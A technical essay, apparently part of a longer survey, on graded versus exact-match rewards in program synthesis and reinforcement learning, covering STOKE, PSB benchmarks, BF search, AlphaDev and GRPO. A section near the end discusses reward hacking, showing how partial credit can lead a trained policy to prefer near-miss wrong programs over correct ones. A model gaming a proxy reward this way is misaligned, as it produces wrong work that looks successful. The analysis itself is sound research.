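Schkufza and colleagues compared the two costs on Montgomery multiplication, a routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library. It multiplies two 64-bit numbers, adds two more and leaves the 128-bit result in two registers. The search reached a cost of zero with the improved cost, but got only slightly further than a purely random search in the same time with the strict one. The code STOKE eventually produced was 16 lines shorter than the output of the gcc compiler at its highest standard optimization setting, and 1.6 times as fast.

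Both costs in this experiment gave partial credit, but the strict one was almost useless even though it rewarded every correct bit in the right place. A graded score therefore doesn't help unless it also gives credit for the partial results that the search produces. The paper's explanation is that the improved cost lets one candidate try several calculations in different registers and get credit for whichever comes closest. This is plausible, but the comparison covers a single routine, and the benefit could be much larger or smaller for others.

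How far a search gets also depends on how it chooses which changes to try. In *Learning to Superoptimize Programs*, Bunel, Desmaison and colleagues (2016) kept the general form of STOKE's cost function, with weights on correctness and speed, and trained a model to choose the changes. On held-out bit-manipulation tasks, their searches reduced the cost to about 32% of the starting program's on average, compared with 54% for STOKE's uniform random choices.

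STOKE's rule works for registers because a misplaced value is easy to repair, often with one instruction that copies it to the right register. The rule would work badly for reversing a list. A program that prints its input unchanged outputs all the correct values, so it would receive only the small penalty for each misplaced one, even though it hasn't reordered anything.

### Printed text

Helmuth and Spector (2015), in *Detailed Problem Descriptions for General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*, collected 29 exercises from introductory programming courses and chose an error function for each type of output. They used Levenshtein distance for most printed text, absolute error for numbers, and a right-or-wrong score for true/false answers and a few other cases. These errors only guide the search. A program counts as a solution only if it has no errors on either the training cases or a withheld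 test set.

When a program prints a number, Helmuth and Spector convert the text back to a number if they can. This matters because edit distance between digit strings is a poor measure of numerical difference. For example, "100" is one edit from "900" but three from "99".

Edit distance also gives every character equal weight, whether or not it was hard to compute. In one exercise the program has to count the vowels in a string and print a sentence such as "The number of syllables is 4". A program that always prints the sentence without the number is one edit away from a 28-character target, so it looks 96% correct even though it hasn't counted any vowels.

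*PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) introduced a second suite of 25 harder problems. The *PSB2 GECCO Talk*, a presentation of the suite, lists the same measures: absolute difference for integers and Levenshtein distance for strings. One example task reverses the longer words in a sentence, so that "Hello all at GECCO" becomes "olleH all at OCCEG". A program that returns the sentence unchanged is 8 edits from the 18-character target. Its Hamming distance is also 8. Alignment doesn't help because no characters are missing or surplus.

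### Execution traces and program texts

Designers can also apply edit distance to a program's behaviour while it runs. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs*, did this in the grid language Karel. They ran a target program and recorded the sequence of states, $\tau_{\text{target}}$. A learner then tried to write a program with the same behaviour, and received the reward

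$$r = 1 - \mathcal{D}(\tau_{\text{target}}, \tau_{\mathcal{P}})$$

where $\tau_{\mathcal{P}}$ is the state sequence of its own program and $\mathcal{D}$ is the normalised Levenshtein distance.

Edit distance handles some mistakes much better than others. If the agent turns left and then right again for no reason, the trace has two extra states and then continues as before. These add 2 to the edit distance, while a position-by-position comparison would misalign everything that follows. But if the agent takes one extra step forward, it may stay one square off for the rest of the run, and then no alignment can make the later states match.

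Liu and colleagues used the reward in only one side experiment, on target programs of 25 to 100 tokens made up of simple actions. Each main task had its own reward, such as the share of markers collected. They compared LEAPS, an earlier system that searches for a single program, with their own system, HPRL, which chains up to five programs together and receives the reward after adding each one.

| Length of target program | LEAPS | HPRL |
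| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 75 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

HPRL's advantage grows with length, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that it can write longer programs than the 40-token ones it was trained on. But the scores are low. If each action adds one state and $\mathcal{D}$ divides by the longer length, a program that reproduced the first 40 of 100 actions and then stopped would score about 0.4. The experiment also can't show whether edit distance was a good choice of reward, because it didn't compare it with another reward.

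Comparing the texts of programs is different from comparing their outputs or traces. Changing a single character in the BF program for reversing a list can leave the output intact or ruin it, depending on the change. The programs `,[.,]` and `,[.,]><><` are four edits apart but always print the same thing.

*Inductive Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data* avoids this problem by requiring that two programs with the same outputs on every input in the data set receive the same loss. A distance between program texts breaks that rule. It also needs a reference program, and it penalises correct programs that are written differently. Training a network to copy reference programs penalises them too, as do the rewards for similarity to a reference patch that some software repair systems use.

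Text distance is safer for choosing among programs that already fit the examples, because it then can't reward a program that fails them. The system in *Multi-modal Program Inference* (2021) first finds programs that satisfy all the given examples, and there can be a great many of these. It then prefers the ones most similar to a pretrained language model's suggestions, comparing how often each operator occurs and using Levenshtein distance between the texts to break ties.

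### Matching the measure to the program

A good measure assigns small distances to mistakes that a search can easily repair. For programs that build numbers by arithmetic, it should grade how far off the value is at each position. For programs that copy, filter or repeat parts of a list, edit distance is usually better, because a typical mistake drops or adds a value. If the task is to delete every 1 from a list, a program that leaves the 1 in [5, 1, 7, 2] is one edit from the target, and a program that leaves three 1s in a longer list is three edits away.

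Sorting and reversing are harder cases. If a program is supposed to sort a list of distinct numbers but returns it unchanged, the longest common subsequence with the correct answer is the longest increasing subsequence of the input. The similarity ratio therefore depends on how nearly sorted the input already was, and the program gets credit because the test was easy.

Schkufza and colleagues say their approach is limited on problems with a single true/false answer, because a long calculation that ends in one bit gives the cost function almost nothing to grade. Even wide outputs can mislead when a program that always returns zero is only one bit off on every test. Success on true/false problems is also less trustworthy. Helmuth and Kelly report that programs evolved for these problems often fail on new data, across very different systems, probably because a program can easily get the right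 answer for the wrong reason when only two answers are possible. They included just one true/false problem in their new suite.

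## Why does a graded score make the search easier?

A graded score can help a search by being dense or by being smooth. It is dense if sampled programs often get different rewards, which gives the learner something to compare. It is smooth if a small edit to a program usually makes a small change to its score. A score can have one property without the other. Giving each program a random score would make the reward dense, but the differences would not guide the search toward a correct program. A score that is zero except within a few edits of a correct program can be smooth without being dense, and it can guide only a search that is already close.

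### Density

Under an exact-match reward, wrong programs all get the same score, so a group without a correct program contains no differences in reward. At a success rate of 1%, only about 15% of groups of 16 include a correct program, and at 0.1%, 1.6% do.

Under a graded score, a group of 16 programs is wasted only if they all get the same score. If $q_s$ is the share of programs with score $s$, this happens with probability $\sum_s q_s^{16}$. Suppose that 80% of programs print nothing and score 0, and that the others get a wide range of scores. All 16 then print nothing with probability $0.8^{16}$, or 2.8%, so about 97% of groups contain different scores even if only one program in a billion is correct. But if 99% of programs print nothing, 85% of groups are wasted however many levels the score has, which is no better than exact match with a success rate of 1%.

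BF helps here because almost any string runs. Abolafia and colleagues found synthesis easier when their interpreter ignored unmatched brackets. They also suggest that their method suits BF because even purely random search can find programs with nonzero reward.

### Smoothness in outputs and in programs

The task of printing HELLO shows how much a smooth score could shorten the search. Each of the five output values can be any of 27 numbers, so there are $27^5$, or about 14.3 million, possible outputs. Someone who guesses outputs and learns only whether the whole word is right needs about 7 million guesses on average. If the score shows every improvement, they can change one value at a time and keep any change that raises the score. Each position has 26 other possible values, so they need to try at most $5 \times 26 = 130$ changes.

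This calculation is about editing outputs, but a synthesis system edits programs. In the BF solution for HELLO, the program makes each letter by adding to or subtracting from the one before, so repairing one letter shifts all the later ones. For example, this program prints [8, 6, 12, 12, 15]:

`++++++++.--.++++++..+++.`

Only the second value is wrong, and only by 1, so the program scores 134 out of 135. Adding the missing `-` corrects that value but lowers the next three, which gives [8, 5, 11, 11, 14] and a score of 132. Adding another `+` before the double dot then completes the word. No single edit improves the original program, so it is a local optimum, and a search that accepts only improvements will stay there.

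Many other edits have no effect. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* measured this on a million random programs, each with six instructions and three true/false inputs. A single random edit left all eight output bits unchanged 73.8% of the time. Most of the other edits changed only a few bits, but a substantial number changed four or all eight. The score therefore stays flat for long stretches, and when it changes, it moves in small steps with some sudden jumps.

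A search can still cross the flat stretches if it accepts edits that leave the score unchanged. The same paper gives three example walks of 50 steps that accepted only neutral or improving edits. Each started from a program that was wrong on all eight inputs, and two reached the target function. Only 3,130 out of a billion random programs compute that function, so random sampling would need about 320,000 programs on average to find it once. Three walks are too few to estimate a success rate, but the difference is large.

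A neural network samples whole programs instead of editing one, but it still benefits from smoothness, because training on one program also makes similar programs more likely. Suppose the network has learned to write a near-miss, a wrong program with a high partial score. It writes each of the near-miss's 100 characters with probability 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 evenly over the other seven commands. A given program that differs from the near-miss in one character then comes up about once in 22,000 samples. One that differs in two characters comes up about once in 3 million samples, and one that differs in three comes up about once in 400 million. With a budget of 20 million programs, this network could find an improvement that is one or two characters away, but probably not one that is three away.

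### Finding a program in parts

A smooth score helps the search only if the edits that lead to a correct program also raise the score along the way. A constant score, for example, is perfectly smooth but gives no guidance. Schkufza and colleagues say their system STOKE can find code in such an enormous search space because its score does rise along the way. In their experience, synthesis works when the search can find a correct program in parts, each of which increases the number of correct bits in the output.

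The evidence is a plot from the Montgomery multiplication run. For the best program so far, it compares the cost, which counts wrong bits, with the share of instructions that also appear in the final solution. As the cost fell, the share rose. The share would rise somewhat anyway, because a search that makes small changes produces programs more and more like its final one as it nears the end. But the cost fell at the same time, so the score was rewarding instructions that the finished program kept.

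Schkufza and colleagues say that many programs have this property but some interesting ones don't. Two examples are calculations that end in a single true/false value and rounding a number up to the next power of two. In the rounding problem, a program that always returns zero gets only one bit wrong per test. The usual method subtracts 1, copies the highest 1 into every lower position and adds 1. For an input of 5, these steps give 0100, 0111 and 1000. A program that lacks only the final addition returns 0111, which is wrong in all four bits, so a plain count of wrong bits rates it four times as bad as the program that always returns zero.

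*Learning Fitness Functions for Machine Programming* found a similar pattern with outputs wider than one bit but still narrow. Its system solved a smaller share of problems whose answer is a single integer than of problems whose answer is a list. This was true for each of three fitness functions used to guide the search.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues say their method needs a reward that rises, at least roughly, as a program gets closer to the correct one. About 30% of their random assembly programs could be built greedily, meaning that adding the best-scoring line at each step led to a solution. For the other 70%, this failed at some step. Their system solved more than 90% of the greedy cases, but they left these out of the main tests because a simple best-first search could solve them too. They expected greedy cases to be rare among the programs people want.

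A graded score can also reward changes that lead to a dead end. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (Rosin, 2018) gives one point for each correct integer in the output and compares two ways of climbing this score. Basic hill-climbing accepts any change that doesn't lower the score. It tends to collect special cases of the form "if the input is X, output Y", each of which earns a point, until the program has no room left. Rosin's alternative, delayed acceptance, spends a long period exploring programs that score at least as well as the one it started from, then adopts the best program it has seen and starts a new period. This favours large gains, which are more likely to come from code that works on many inputs.

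One task was to count the steps in a Collatz sequence, which halves each even number, and triples each odd number and adds 1, until it reaches 1. Delayed acceptance solved it in 18 of 30 runs and basic hill-climbing in none. A typical successful run passed through a simple program that repeatedly multiplied by 3, divided by 4 and counted the steps. Its answers were often wrong, but it had the loop and most of the arithmetic that the solution needed. Rosin calls such a program a stepping stone. On a slow sorting task, delayed acceptance succeeded in 60% of runs and basic hill-climbing in 5%. Basic hill-climbing did better on one of the 19 tasks, multiplying together the squares of the numbers in a list. Both methods used the same graded score, so the differences came from how the search used it.

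The same condition matters when a language model makes the edits. In AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite programs and an evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 67 mathematical problems and reports that it performs very well when it can climb a smooth score and sometimes performs poorly otherwise. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025), which also used AlphaEvolve, says that the scoring function largely determines what the system can discover. A language model's edits are more sensible than random character changes, but they don't remove local optima. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied six algorithm-design tasks with six models and found rugged landscapes with many separate peaks.

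### Priority queue training

The main result of Abolafia and colleagues concerns a learning method that makes good use of a graded score. Their priority queue training keeps the ten best distinct programs found so far. The network trains to make these programs more likely, then samples new ones, and any that score high enough enter the queue. With $K = 10$ programs $y_1,\dots,y_K$ in the queue, the network maximises

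$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \pi_\theta(y_k)$$

plus a bonus for variety. The queue starts empty and the network starts with random weights, so the system never sees an example of a correct program.

Abolafia and colleagues compared this method with policy gradient, a combination of the two, a genetic algorithm and uniform random search. They ran each method 25 times on each of 26 BF tasks, with up to 20 million programs per run. A run succeeded if it found a program that passed all the training tests (16 for most tasks). They then checked the program on held-out tests, for a total of 1,000 tests per task. The table shows averages over the 26 tasks.

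| Method | Successes on training tests (of 25) | Successes on held-out tests (of 25) | Programs run (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random search | 2.5 | 1.0 | 18.6 |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 | 18.4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 | 14.5 |
| Priority queue | 13.0 | 5.7 | 12.7 |
| Priority queue and policy gradient | 12.9 | 5.4 | 12.7 |

Success varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The priority queue solved 17 tasks at least once on the training tests, nine of them in at least 24 runs. Six tasks, including dividing a number by two and removing adjacent duplicates, went unsolved by every method.

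On the HELLO task, the priority queue succeeded in all 25 runs, while policy gradient and random search never did. It needed 3.3 million programs on average, far more than the 130 changes that would be enough if it could edit the output directly. But random search ran 500 million programs over its 25 runs without ever printing the word, while the same number of random five-letter strings would include HELLO about 35 times. A random program is thus much less likely to print HELLO than a random string is to match it, yet with the graded score the priority queue needed fewer tries on average than guessing random strings would.

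On the task of deleting every 1 from a list, the priority queue found a program that passed the training tests in 18 runs, but none of the 18 passed the held-out tests. A program from a separate run, `,-[+.,-]+[,.]`, suggests why. It copies values until it reaches a 1, skips that 1 and then copies everything that follows, so it fails if the list contains another 1. The 18 programs would also have earned full reward under exact-match scoring, because the training tests were too weak to rule them out.

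The system solved list reversal only when the tests were fixed. Abolafia and colleagues don't explain this, but changing tests make scores hard to compare. If each program gets one list of random length, a correct program may get a list with a single value and score 27 points, the maximum when there are 27 possible values. A program that copies its input could get [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], score 123 points out of 135, and rank higher in the queue. Differences in the maximum can't be the whole explanation, because the system also failed with five random lists of lengths 1 to 5, where the maximum is always the same. Even then, a poor program can outrank a better one if its lists happen to be easier to reverse.

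Abolafia and colleagues reported no run with an exact-match reward, but random search is a rough substitute for one. An exact-match reward stays at 0 until a program passes every test, and the run then ends, so a learner would never train on a success. Its only feedback would be the penalties for programs that run too long, so it would sample more or less at random. If so, the graded score helped the priority queue a great deal, since the queue averaged 13.0 successes and random search averaged 2.5. But policy gradient used the same graded score and averaged only 3.3.

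### The same search with and without grading

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Learning Large Logic Programs By Going Beyond Entailment*, directly compared a graded score with an all-or-nothing one. Their system, Brute, first generates a library of small routines and then chains them together. At each step it takes the unfinished program whose output is closest to the target and tries adding each routine to the end. The control version treats an output's distance from the target as 0 if it is exactly right and 1 otherwise. Everything else is the same, including a limit of 60 seconds per task. Brute has no policy to train, so the comparison tests only whether the score helps the search choose which program to extend.

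The result depended on the task:

| Task | Graded measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing text as pixels | Hamming distance | Graded version solved 86% of three-character images and 25% of five-character ones; control solved none |
| Moving a ball with a robot | Manhattan distance | Graded version did better on grids of 6 × 6 and larger, and solved 67% of tasks at 10 × 10 |
| Transforming strings | Edit distance | Control did slightly better at every number of training examples |

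Drawing is close to the ideal case because a routine added to the end of the program can set one more pixel correctly without changing the others. The search can therefore build the image in parts. This is much more like correcting HELLO one letter at a time than editing the middle of a BF program.

The string tasks failed for the opposite reason. One task was to return the first letter of a word as a capital, so "james" should become "J". Brute found a routine that deletes everything except the last letter. The result, "s", is only one substitution away from "J". Brute then spent its remaining time extending this routine, which couldn't lead to a solution because it had already deleted the letter it needed. A similar problem slowed Brute in the robot tasks, where it sometimes moved the robot to the ball's destination before fetching the ball. On string tasks that needed larger programs,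 the graded version typically did better than the control.

### How far apart should the scores be?

Some searches, such as priority queue training, use only the order of the scores. All ten programs in the queue have equal weight, however far ahead the best one is. Policy gradient multiplies each update by the reward minus a baseline, so the size of the lead matters. This may be part of the reason policy gradient did so badly in BF, where a program that copies the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] instead of reversing it still gets 91% of the maximum score. A correct program scores just a little higher, so policy gradient favors it only slightly.

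A designer can change the spacing to make the last few corrections count for more. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, tried this in AlphaDev-S, a version of STOKE's search that they adapted to sorting. They built it for comparison with AlphaDev, their reinforcement-learning system. If $E$ of $P$ items are in the wrong place, the three costs they tried were

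$$\frac{E}{P}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{E}{P}}, \qquad \sqrt{E}$$

The square-root score worked best. Going from ten errors to nine lowers it by $\sqrt{10}-\sqrt{9}$, or about 0.16, while fixing the last error lowers it by 1. Under $E/P$, every correction lowers the score by the same amount.

The spacing matters because AlphaDev-S also penalizes program length. If removing an instruction reduces the length penalty by 0.5, for example, the search will remove it even if that causes a tenth error, which adds only 0.16. It won't remove an instruction from a correct program if that causes an error, because the first error adds 1.

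Square-root spacing would also affect the group-relative advantages in GRPO. Suppose four programs have 10, 9, 1 and 0 errors. If the reward is minus the number of errors, the correct program's advantage is 0.22 higher than that of the program with one error. If the reward is minus the square root of that number, the gap is 0.75.

The AlphaDev-S result is only weak evidence that this kind of spacing helps. The paper gives no figures for the comparison, and for a given task $\sqrt{E}$ and $\sqrt{E/P}$ differ only by the constant factor $\sqrt{P}$. Their relative spacing is identical, so $\sqrt{E}$ must have performed better for another reason, such as its greater weight relative to the length penalty.

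Even with the best cost function, AlphaDev-S failed to find the optimal programs for sorting three, four or five items when it started from an empty program, and it found no correct program for lists of varying length. The stochastic search tried up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev tried at most 12 million. When Mankowitz and colleagues started AlphaDev-S from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length tasks. They suggest that it explores too close to its starting point to leave the region of incorrect programs.

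## Does partial credit change which program is best?

If a score reaches its maximum only for an exact match, a program that passes every test still ranks first. Under Abolafia and colleagues' positional score, a program gets the maximum total only if it prints the correct list on every test, which is also the condition for an exact-match reward of 1. The same holds for normalised edit distance and pass rate.

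Partial credit and exact match also have the same best policies, provided that some program within the length and time limits passes every test. If partial credit is scaled so that a fully correct program gets 1 and every other program gets less, a policy's expected score under either reward can reach 1 only if it never writes a wrong program. If no program passes every test, exact match gives every program 0, while partial credit is highest for the wrong program whose outputs are closest to the correct ones.

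The guarantee covers only the top of the ranking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a substitute reward "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and shows that this is a very strong condition when policies can be random. Partial credit fails it. Suppose some wrong programs score 0 and a near-miss scores 0.9. A policy that writes a correct program 50% of the time and a zero-scoring one otherwise has an expected score of 0.5. Switching to the near-miss every time raises the expected score to 0.9 but lowers the success rate from 50% to 0. A similar example exists for any score that distinguishes between wrong programs, so the only way to rule out such examples is to give every wrong program the same score, as the exact-match reward does.

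Partial credit does not change which program is best for a learner that always writes the same program for a single problem, because a correct program scores higher than any wrong one. But most language models train on many problems at once, and partial credit can then favor wrong programs even without randomness. A near-miss on every problem gives a higher average score than solving half of the problems and scoring 0 on the rest.

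### An approach that works half the time

Suppose a policy can take a cautious approach, which always produces an incorrect program with a partial score of 0.9, or a risky approach, which produces a correct program half the time and otherwise scores 0. The cautious approach has the higher average partial score, 0.9 against 0.5, but its average exact-match reward is 0, compared with 0.5 for the risky approach.

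The same reversal appears in the updates, for example when a GRPO group contains two programs from each approach and one of the risky programs is correct.

| Program | Partial score | Advantage | Exact match | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 0.9 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | +0.49 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Risky, correct | 1 | +0.74 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Risky, failed | 0 | −1.72 | 0 | −0.58 |

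Under the partial score, the correct program still has the largest advantage, but the failure next to it outweighs that advantage. The risky approach averages −0.49, so the policy moves away from it.

How well the failures score also matters. If the near-miss scores $s$ and the failures of the risky approach score $f$ on average, the partial score favours the risky approach only if its success rate $p$ satisfies

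$$p + (1-p)f > s, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{s-f}{1-f}$$

With $s = 0.9$, the risky approach has to work more than 90% of the time if $f = 0$, but only more than 50% of the time if $f = 0.8$. So the conflict is worst when a small mistake in a good program ruins its output, as often happens in BF.

All of this assumes that the policy can't learn to write the correct program every time. If it could, the risky approach would score 1 and both rewards would favour it. Training does push the policy towards the correct program, which has the largest advantage in the group, but the policy may abandon the risky approach first. A policy might also stay unreliable. A network that gets each character right with probability 0.94 writes the 11-character reversing program correctly only 51% of the time. The bonus for variety that Abolafia and colleagues used also discourages a policy from putting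 all its probability on one program.

The conflict shrinks if the system may try several times and keep the best result. With four attempts, the risky approach succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%, so its expected best score of 0.94 beats the near-miss even under partial credit. Bunel and colleagues trained a network to maximise the expected reward of the best of $C$ programs, so that it could spread probability over several candidates. They used an exact-match reward. The share of Karel problems for which at least one of the network's top five programs generalised rose from 79.3% to 82.1%. As they point out, the objective assumes that the system can recognise the correct program among its samples, although a wrong program may also fit all the given examples.

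### A target that the learner can't be sure of

Even a learner that optimises perfectly can prefer a wrong answer if it doesn't know the right one. Suppose the correct output is 110, 101 or 011 with probability 0.3 each, and 000 with probability 0.1.

| Answer | Expected Hamming distance | Chance of being exactly right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 111 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 110 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 000 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

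The answer 111 has the smallest expected distance, although it is never correct. Each bit is 1 with probability 0.6, so 1 is the best guess at every position.

Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2010), in *Regret Analysis for Performance Metrics in Multi-Label Classification*, studied this problem for items with several labels. A classifier minimises expected Hamming loss, the share of wrong labels, by choosing the most probable value of each label separately. It minimises expected subset 0/1 loss, which counts any mistake as a complete failure, by choosing the most probable combination of labels. They relate this to the difference in information theory between decoding a noisy message bit by bit and decoding it as a whole codeword.

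They also give two conditions under which the best answers coincide. The first is that the labels are independent given the input. If the three bits above were independent, 111 would have probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and would also be the most probable combination. The second is that some combination has a probability of at least 0.5, because each of its labels is then also the most probable value at its position. A known target has probability 1, so it meets the second condition.

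When neither condition holds, the loss can be large. Suppose the target is 10 with probability 0.49, 01 with probability 0.49 and 11 with probability 0.02. Each bit is 1 with probability 0.51, so 11 has the lowest expected Hamming distance, but it is right only 2% of the time, compared with 49% for either 10 or 01. Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the loss in exact-match success is always less than 50 percentage points but can come arbitrarily close to 50. Choosing the most probable combination can cause an even larger loss in per-bit accuracy. With ten bits, it can raise the share of wrong bits by up to about 67 percentage points.

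A good average Hamming score doesn't guarantee many exact answers. If each output has $m$ values, the failure rate (the share of outputs with any wrong value) is at least the share of wrong values and at most $m$ times that share. For example, if outputs have 100 values and 1% of all values are wrong, the system could get 99% of outputs exactly right and every value wrong in the rest, or it could get one value wrong in every output and so have no exact answers.

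Grading by the size of the error leads to a similar compromise. If the correct value is 0 with probability 0.4, 100 with probability 0.2 and 200 with probability 0.4, then always printing 100 gives the smallest expected absolute error, 80 compared with 100 for printing 0 or 200, but it is correct half as often as either. This is also why, in the earlier result, a program that can't detect the end of its input does best to print a list of median length.

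None of this applies when the scorer knows the correct outputs and the learner can write any program for one fixed task, as in the BF experiments. The uncertainty arises when a network writes programs from an ambiguous description and hidden tests check the result. It also arises when a program can't distinguish its inputs. Suppose ten tests expect 110, 101 and 011 three times each and 000 once, and a program prints the same output for every input. Printing 111 gets the best Hamming score but passes no tests, while printing 110 passes three.

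The pass rate favours 110 in that example, but the pass rate has the same weakness across whole tests. Suppose the three bits are instead the expected answers to three yes/no tests, with the same uncertainty about which set of answers is right. A program that always answers "yes" has a higher expected pass rate (60%) than one that answers 110 (53%), even though only the second could pass all three tests.

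How much this matters for a learner with limited data is less clear. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, object that the analysis by Dembczyński and colleagues assumes a known probability distribution and a classifier that can represent any rule. They note that when there are few labels, methods that optimise Hamming loss often get at least as many exact matches as methods that target exact matches directly. They explain this with bounds on the error on new data. The part of the exact-match bound that depends on sample size grows in proportion to the number of labels for a method trained on Hamming loss, but only with the square root of that number for a method trained directly on exact matches. However, the direct method usually has a higher training loss, so it tends to do better only when there are many labels.

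This supports partial credit to some extent, since an easier objective can lead to more exact successes even if its ideal answer is different. The comparison with reinforcement learning is loose because the classifiers in that study see the correct labels during training. The direct method also uses a smooth substitute for subset 0/1 loss, so it avoids the problem of getting zero reward on every attempt.

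### A bonus for short programs

Adding another term to a partial score can give a wrong program the highest total reward, even when the targets are known and the optimiser is perfect. When Abolafia and colleagues let program length vary, they added a bonus of $1 - |P|/L_{\max}$, where $|P|$ is the length of the program and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. Suppose the maximum is 100 characters and a perfect output earns 1. A five-character program that scores 0.9 for a near-miss gets $0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85$ in total, while a correct program of 60 characters gets $1 + 0.40 = 1.40$.

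This can't happen with an exact-match reward, because a correct program gets at least 1 in total and a wrong program with at least one character gets at most 0.99.

A near-miss with score $s$ beats a correct program if it is shorter by more than $100(1-s)$ characters. In the list-reversing task, the copying program `,[.,].` has six characters, five fewer than the reversing program, so it wins if it scores more than 0.95. With $B = 256$, it scores 99.4% on the test [1, 2, 3, 4, 0], which brings its total to 1.93, compared with 1.89 for the correct program. With $B = 27$, its total is 1.88, so the correct program wins. The interpreter's base therefore determines which program is best on this test.

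Abolafia and colleagues did find the 11-character reversing program in the experiment with the length bonus. They used a different set of tests, and their search only had to find the program at some point, whether or not it had the highest reward.

A smaller length bonus makes a near-miss less likely to beat a correct program, but with a finely graded score the bonus must be tiny to rule this out. With 16 tests of five bytes each, the maximum score is 20,480 points, and a program that gets one value wrong by 1 loses a single point. Saving one character earns 205 points, about 1% of the maximum. To guarantee that no near-miss wins, a designer would have to reduce the difference in bonus between the shortest and longest programs to less than one point. If the score is instead the pass rate over the same 16 tests, a program that fails one test scores 1/16 below full marks, so it must be at least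 seven characters shorter than a correct program to win. Designers can also widen this gap by adding a large enough bonus for passing every test.

Rewards for speed create the same trade-off. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), researchers at Meta report that adding execution time to a reward for correct code can produce programs that are barely faster and fail more often. They attribute this to noisy timing, sparse rewards and instability in GRPO, so failures may still increase during training even when the reward formula ranks correct programs first.

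### A search that stops at the first success

Runs in the main BF experiments ended at the first program that passed all the training tests, so the reward affected the search only through how it ranked failing programs. If Abolafia and colleagues had set the reward for a correct program to 1,000 or −1 and kept the separate check for success, every run would have gone the same way until it stopped.

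The guarantee about the best program is true, but it doesn't help this kind of search, which needs a ranking that favors the failing programs most likely to lead it to a correct one. The positional score may do the opposite. On the test [1, 2, 3, 4, 0] with $B = 256$, the reversing program with `>` in place of `<` scores 20%, although it is one edit from a correct program. The copying program scores 99.4% but is six edits from the same solution.

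A bad ranking does less harm here than in the other cases, because the search never accepts a near-miss as a solution. The bad ranking wastes time and may cause the run to fail. It does more harm if the system returns its highest-scoring program when time runs out, because the ranking then determines the output.

### What each learner does with a gap between scores

The effect of partial credit also depends on how the learner uses the scores. Suppose the learner compares two programs that score 0 and 1 in one case, and 0.90 and 0.91 in another.

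| Learner | What matters | Scores 0 and 1 | Scores 0.90 and 0.91 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient, with the mean as baseline | Size of the difference | −0.5 and +0.5 | −0.005 and +0.005 |
| Priority queue | Rank | Better program first | Better program first |
| Genetic algorithm with roulette selection | Ratio | Chosen 0% and 100% of the time | Chosen 49.7% and 50.3% of the time |
| GRPO | Difference relative to the group's spread | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

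Policy gradient's sensitivity to the size of rewards may have held it back in BF, but it also helps, because a tiny gain in reward can't outweigh the loss of a correct program.

A priority queue keeps the best programs found instead of averaging over attempts, so an approach that works half the time is not penalized for its failures. One success is enough to put a correct program in the queue. If the search continues after that, the queue itself distorts what the network learns. With one correct program and nine near-misses in the queue, the training objective is highest when the network writes each of the ten with probability 0.1, which is not the best policy under either reward.

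The genetic algorithm that Abolafia and colleagues used for comparison chooses parents with probability proportional to their scores. Adding 10 to every score would make its choices almost random, but wouldn't affect a policy gradient with a suitable baseline.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.90 and 0.91 produce almost exactly the same updates as scores of 0 and 1. If one program in a group of 16 scores 0.91 and the rest score 0.90, its advantage is about +3.9. Under exact match, a single correct program would get the same advantage if the other 15 scored zero.

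In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect for a model that recommends films, books and music. With groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the rewards are equal, so dividing by it changes the size of the updates by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. If the reward is the share of 40 people who suggested a title, a title that one person suggested can get the same advantage as one that all 40 suggested. Similarly, a program that passes one of 40 tests when the rest of its group passes none would get the same advantage as if it had passed all 40. One of their training runs with fractional rewards diverged, but another, with a different model and controls on the length of its lists, trained normally. They describe the amplification as a worst case, not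 the typical outcome.

Experiments with other kinds of reward suggest the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when a learned model supplied dense, noisy rewards, but made little difference on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards. A score computed from a program's output on fixed tests has no random noise, but it can still contain differences unrelated to progress, such as when a wrong value happens to be numerically close. The division magnifies these differences too.

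GRPO's division by the standard deviation can change the goal of training when one network learns from many problems. Suppose that a more elaborate style of programming raises the score from 0.90 to 0.91 on two problems and lowers it from 1 to 0 on a third. If each group contains one program in each style, the elaborate style gets advantages of +1, +1 and −1. GRPO therefore pushes the network towards the elaborate style on balance, although that style gains only 0.02 in total on the first two problems and loses a correct program on the third. Policy gradient without the division would push the network away from the elaborate style. So would GRPO with an exact-match reward, because only the third problem would then produce an update.

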